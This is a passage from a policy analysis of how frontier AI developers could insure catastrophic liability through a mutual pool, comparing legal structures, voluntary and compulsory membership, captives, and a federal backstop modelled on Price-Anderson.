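Each developer in the example pool pays about $250 million a year on average, but the pool pays for a member's disaster only after that member's shareholders have lost everything. While an oil company that joined OIL could get help rebuilding its refinery, a developer's shareholders would get mainly indirect benefits, such as the right to inspect rivals and a better reputation with customers.

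Developers starting a pool for their own benefit would probably want it to pay before a member had spent its own assets. That would make membership more attractive but also create the moral hazard that Friedman's exhaustion rule is meant to avoid.

Even early payments would matter little to the richest developers. Trout considers it extremely unlikely that a $20 billion liability would leave Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon unable to pay, but entirely plausible that it would bankrupt many start-ups. He used company figures from 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, so he counted it among the companies at risk. Anthropic now has far more than $20 billion in cash. As developers grow richer, they have less need for a few billion dollars of cover from each other.

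Trout notes that large companies also buy insurance for help handling claims and preventing losses. But frontier developers may think their own engineers understand the risks better than an insurer would. Overconfident managers would see even less reason to join a pool.

Legal uncertainty weakens demand further. A developer that expects courts to blame its customers would not think it needed cover. Cover might even increase the damages, because courts in many places, including the United States, take it into account. Trout adds that a developer may expect the government to rescue it if its technology seems vital to the economy or national security.

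Pressure from customers could lead developers to form a pool. CSIS says business customers routinely refuse to deal with suppliers that cannot prove they have the relevant insurance, and Trout calls general liability and cyber policies practically a prerequisite for selling AI to large companies. If hospitals and banks also demanded catastrophe cover, developers might form a mutual to keep those customers. But a hospital mainly wants protection against its own losses and lawsuits, and has much less reason to ask whether the developer could compensate strangers after a disaster elsewhere.

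Investors have mixed incentives too. Those who own shares in several developers would lose money on all of them if one disaster damaged the whole industry, so they might want the companies to inspect each other. But they already spread their risk by owning many companies, so they do not need each one to buy insurance.

Trout concludes that developers are unlikely to form a mutual by default, because they would have to trust their competitors, make believable promises, avoid antitrust trouble and overcome disagreements about how dangerous AI is. Some utilities founded Nuclear Mutual Limited in 1973 to insure their plants, so he is not quite right that nuclear operators created no mutual until after Three Mile Island. But this does little to weaken his conclusion about AI, since that mutual, like OIL, protected its members' own property.

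A small voluntary pool is more plausible than a large one. After one developer had paid a costly claim that no insurer would cover, several developers might agree to share future losses of that kind, up to a few hundred million dollars. This would give them useful practice in pricing and inspection, but it would leave most of a $25 billion residual loss unpaid.

### Legal forms

Developers that wanted a mutual could form a risk retention group, which is a liability insurer owned by businesses with similar risks. Congress created the current rules for these groups in 1986, during the liability crisis that also led to the founding of ACE and XL. A group needs a licence from only one state to operate in all of them, though the others keep some powers over it. ALAS, which began in Bermuda, later set up a risk retention group in Vermont.

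A risk retention group can cover its members' liability to the public, but not damage to their own data centres or their liability to injured employees. State guaranty funds do not protect its policyholders, so victims might go unpaid if the group failed. Federal law forbids the group from excluding a company solely to give its members a competitive advantage. That could help a small developer like G if the existing members rejected it to protect their sales, but it might not stop them from charging G too much.

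An offshore group captive in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands could cover property as well as liability and might suit members from several countries. But US states restrict sales by insurers they have not licensed, so a licensed insurer may have to issue the policies and pass the risk to the captive through reinsurance, an arrangement called fronting. The licensed insurer would charge a fee and probably require collateral, because it would still owe the claims if the captive could not pay.

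The United States also taxes premiums paid to foreign insurers, at 4% for direct liability cover and 1% for reinsurance, unless an exception applies or the insurer chooses to pay US income tax instead. If the example pool charged premiums equal to its expected losses of $1.5 billion a year, the annual tax would be $60 million for direct cover or $15 million for reinsurance.

An ordinary mutual with a full state licence would face closer supervision and stricter capital rules. It would take longer to set up, but it would probably be the easiest form to use for compulsory insurance. Instead of forming an insurer, the members could sign a contract to pay each other's losses, although state regulators might treat this as selling insurance without a licence.

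### Voluntary or compulsory?

A law could leave developers free to join, require them to have insurance, which a mutual could provide, or make them all join the same mutual. The table shows how each option would deal with four difficult cases.

| | Voluntary mutual | Duty to have insurance | Compulsory membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price does not reflect risk | Careful developers leave | Careful developers may form their own mutual | Careful developers stay and overpay |
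| Reckless developer refuses to join | It continues without cover | It must find another insurer or stop | It must join or stop |
| Foreign developer | It joins only if it sees a benefit | The duty can apply if it does business in the country | The same, but it must join a mutual that its rivals may control |
| Openly released model | The mutual can inspect only members' models | The developer must have cover before release | The same, but every other developer shares the risk |

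The uneven pool from earlier shows how a voluntary mutual could lose most of its members. Suppose it charges all six developers $250 million a year, although fair premiums would be $125 million for A and C, $250 million for B, D and F, and $500 million for E. A and C are overpaying, so they leave. The mutual must now charge the other four $312.5 million each to cover their expected losses. B, D and F then leave as well, leaving only E, the riskiest developer.

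If insurance were mandatory, A and C could insure each other. This would reward them for being careful, but each would depend entirely on the other for help with its losses. If C caused a $25 billion residual loss, A would have to pay all of it or leave victims without full compensation. A minimum rating for insurers would probably rule out such a small mutual unless it had a great deal of capital or reinsurance.

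Compulsory membership would keep all six in the pool, but expelling E would then shut down its frontier business, so a regulator, rather than E's competitors, would need to make that decision. The mutual could still raise E's premium and tell the regulator what its inspectors had found.

A country could reach foreign developers more easily if its businesses had to check the developers' insurance. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. CSIS explains that tankers needed this insurance to unload at nearly all major oil ports, and Iran's exports fell sharply. Cloud companies and large customers could similarly refuse to deal with AI developers that lack approved cover. But a foreign AI service can reach users over the internet without passing through anything like a port.

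Governments would also have to decide whose insurance to accept. According to CSIS, China is using state-controlled insurers to expand cover for companies that adopt AI. If such an insurer also covered a Chinese developer, US regulators would need to decide whether to trust it to pay American victims. A Chinese developer might refuse to let a mutual owned by its American rivals inspect its models.

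Openly released models are even harder to insure. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can copy them and remove the safeguards. An insurer cannot recall every copy, and the developer may earn nothing from later use. The mutual could inspect the model and charge a single premium before release, but it would have to estimate the risk of misuse by strangers over many years.

Suppose a developer publishes a model in 2027 and leaves the mutual in 2028, and criminals use a modified copy to cause a disaster in 2029. The contract would need to specify whether the mutual still pays. If cover lasts indefinitely, future members may pay for a model released before they joined. If cover ends with membership, the mutual would not cover harm the model causes after the developer leaves. Courts might also find that only the people who modified or misused the model were liable, in which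 case the developer's liability insurance would pay nothing.

A duty to insure that applied only to frontier developers would spare university researchers and small companies from buying billions in cover. But someone could still make an older or smaller open model dangerous. Trout suggests that if the duty extended to smaller developers, the required cover could rise with their activity.

### Why Trout would bar pure captives

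A rich developer could meet a general requirement to carry insurance by putting $2 billion into its own insurance subsidiary, known as a pure captive. Victims could claim that money, but Trout argues that a pure captive would do little to correct overconfidence, the race for market share or the shortage of safety research.

An ordinary insurer also worries about its credit rating, because a poor one drives customers away. A captive's only customer is its owner. Trout expects that if the parent wanted to take more risk, the captive would agree and accept a lower rating. He also warns that the mutual would lose its richest potential members, leaving smaller developers with nowhere to buy cover and making it harder for them to compete.

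Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the heads of OpenAI and xAI, would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars already has plenty to lose, and moving some of its money into a subsidiary does not increase that amount.

Developers could get around the ban through fronting, in which a licensed insurer might sell a developer a $2 billion policy and reinsure the whole amount with the developer's captive. To prevent this, lawmakers would need to require the outside insurer to keep a substantial part of the risk.

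A developer could still use a captive beneath the mutual. The captive could pay the first $200 million of a claim, for example, and the mutual the next $1.8 billion. OIL already reinsures some members' captives, and a captive can own shares in OIL if its parent guarantees the payments. The developer would keep the convenience of its captive, and its rivals would still have a reason to check the developer's safety.

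### Public money above the pool

In September 2026, Gregory Allen of CSIS proposed a federal backstop based on the layers of the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurance would pay first, the industry would pay next through retrospective premiums, and the government would pay for losses above both. CSIS credits Trout and colleagues with a version with roughly $500 million in the first layer and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, but considers the order of the layers more important than the amounts.

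CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop in stages, after the government has started collecting data on AI incidents. Without that data, nobody would know how large the guarantee should be. Congress would also have to define the kind of model failure that qualifies, set a minimum total loss and choose an official to certify the event.

The wording matters because disputes over it can take years to resolve. The drug company Merck and its insurers, including ACE American, disagreed about whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. They settled in January 2024, the day before a hearing in New Jersey's highest court. Victims of an AI disaster could face a similar wait if the government and the pool disputed whether the disaster qualified.

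A public backstop can make companies less careful from the day Congress passes it, even if the government never pays a claim. CSIS leaves out this effect when it argues that the backstop would cost nothing if private insurance developed well enough that nobody ever used it.

Whether government backing would weaken monitoring depends on how much the companies pay before the government does. Suppose a developer, F, has $50 billion and causes $100 billion of damage. F pays all $50 billion, its five rivals pay $5 billion each, and the government pays the remaining $25 billion. Cutting F's yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.6% then saves each rival an expected $20 million a year. The saving would be the same without the public money, because each rival's payment is capped at $5 billion either way.

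F's own incentives could change much more. If the law let F pay only the first $500 million, its rivals would still pay $25 billion, but the government would owe $74.5 billion. The same safeguard would then be worth $2 million a year to F's shareholders, down from $200 million. F would have far less reason to cooperate, though its rivals would have as much reason to monitor it as before. Friedman's exhaustion rule would avoid this problem.

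Developers might also use the backstop to argue for lower caps. If each rival owed at most $2 billion, the pool would pay $10 billion instead of $25 billion. Each rival would then save only $8 million a year by reducing F's risk, and taxpayers would cover another $15 billion of the loss.

Even without a formal government backstop, developers might expect a rescue. Trout and colleagues argue that governments cannot credibly promise to refuse emergency relief or to let a critical industry collapse. An explicit agreement would at least let the government charge developers for the backstop.

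If each of the six developers had a 1% yearly chance of causing the $100 billion disaster, and the government paid the last $25 billion, a fair charge for that cover would be about $1.5 billion a year, or $250 million per developer. If each developer's charge depended on its inspection results, F would save $100 million a year by cutting its chance of disaster to 0.6%. The government could also refuse to cover a pool whose inspectors had no access to unreleased models. Public money could strengthen monitoring if officials were willing to raise a powerful company's charge or withdraw its protection.
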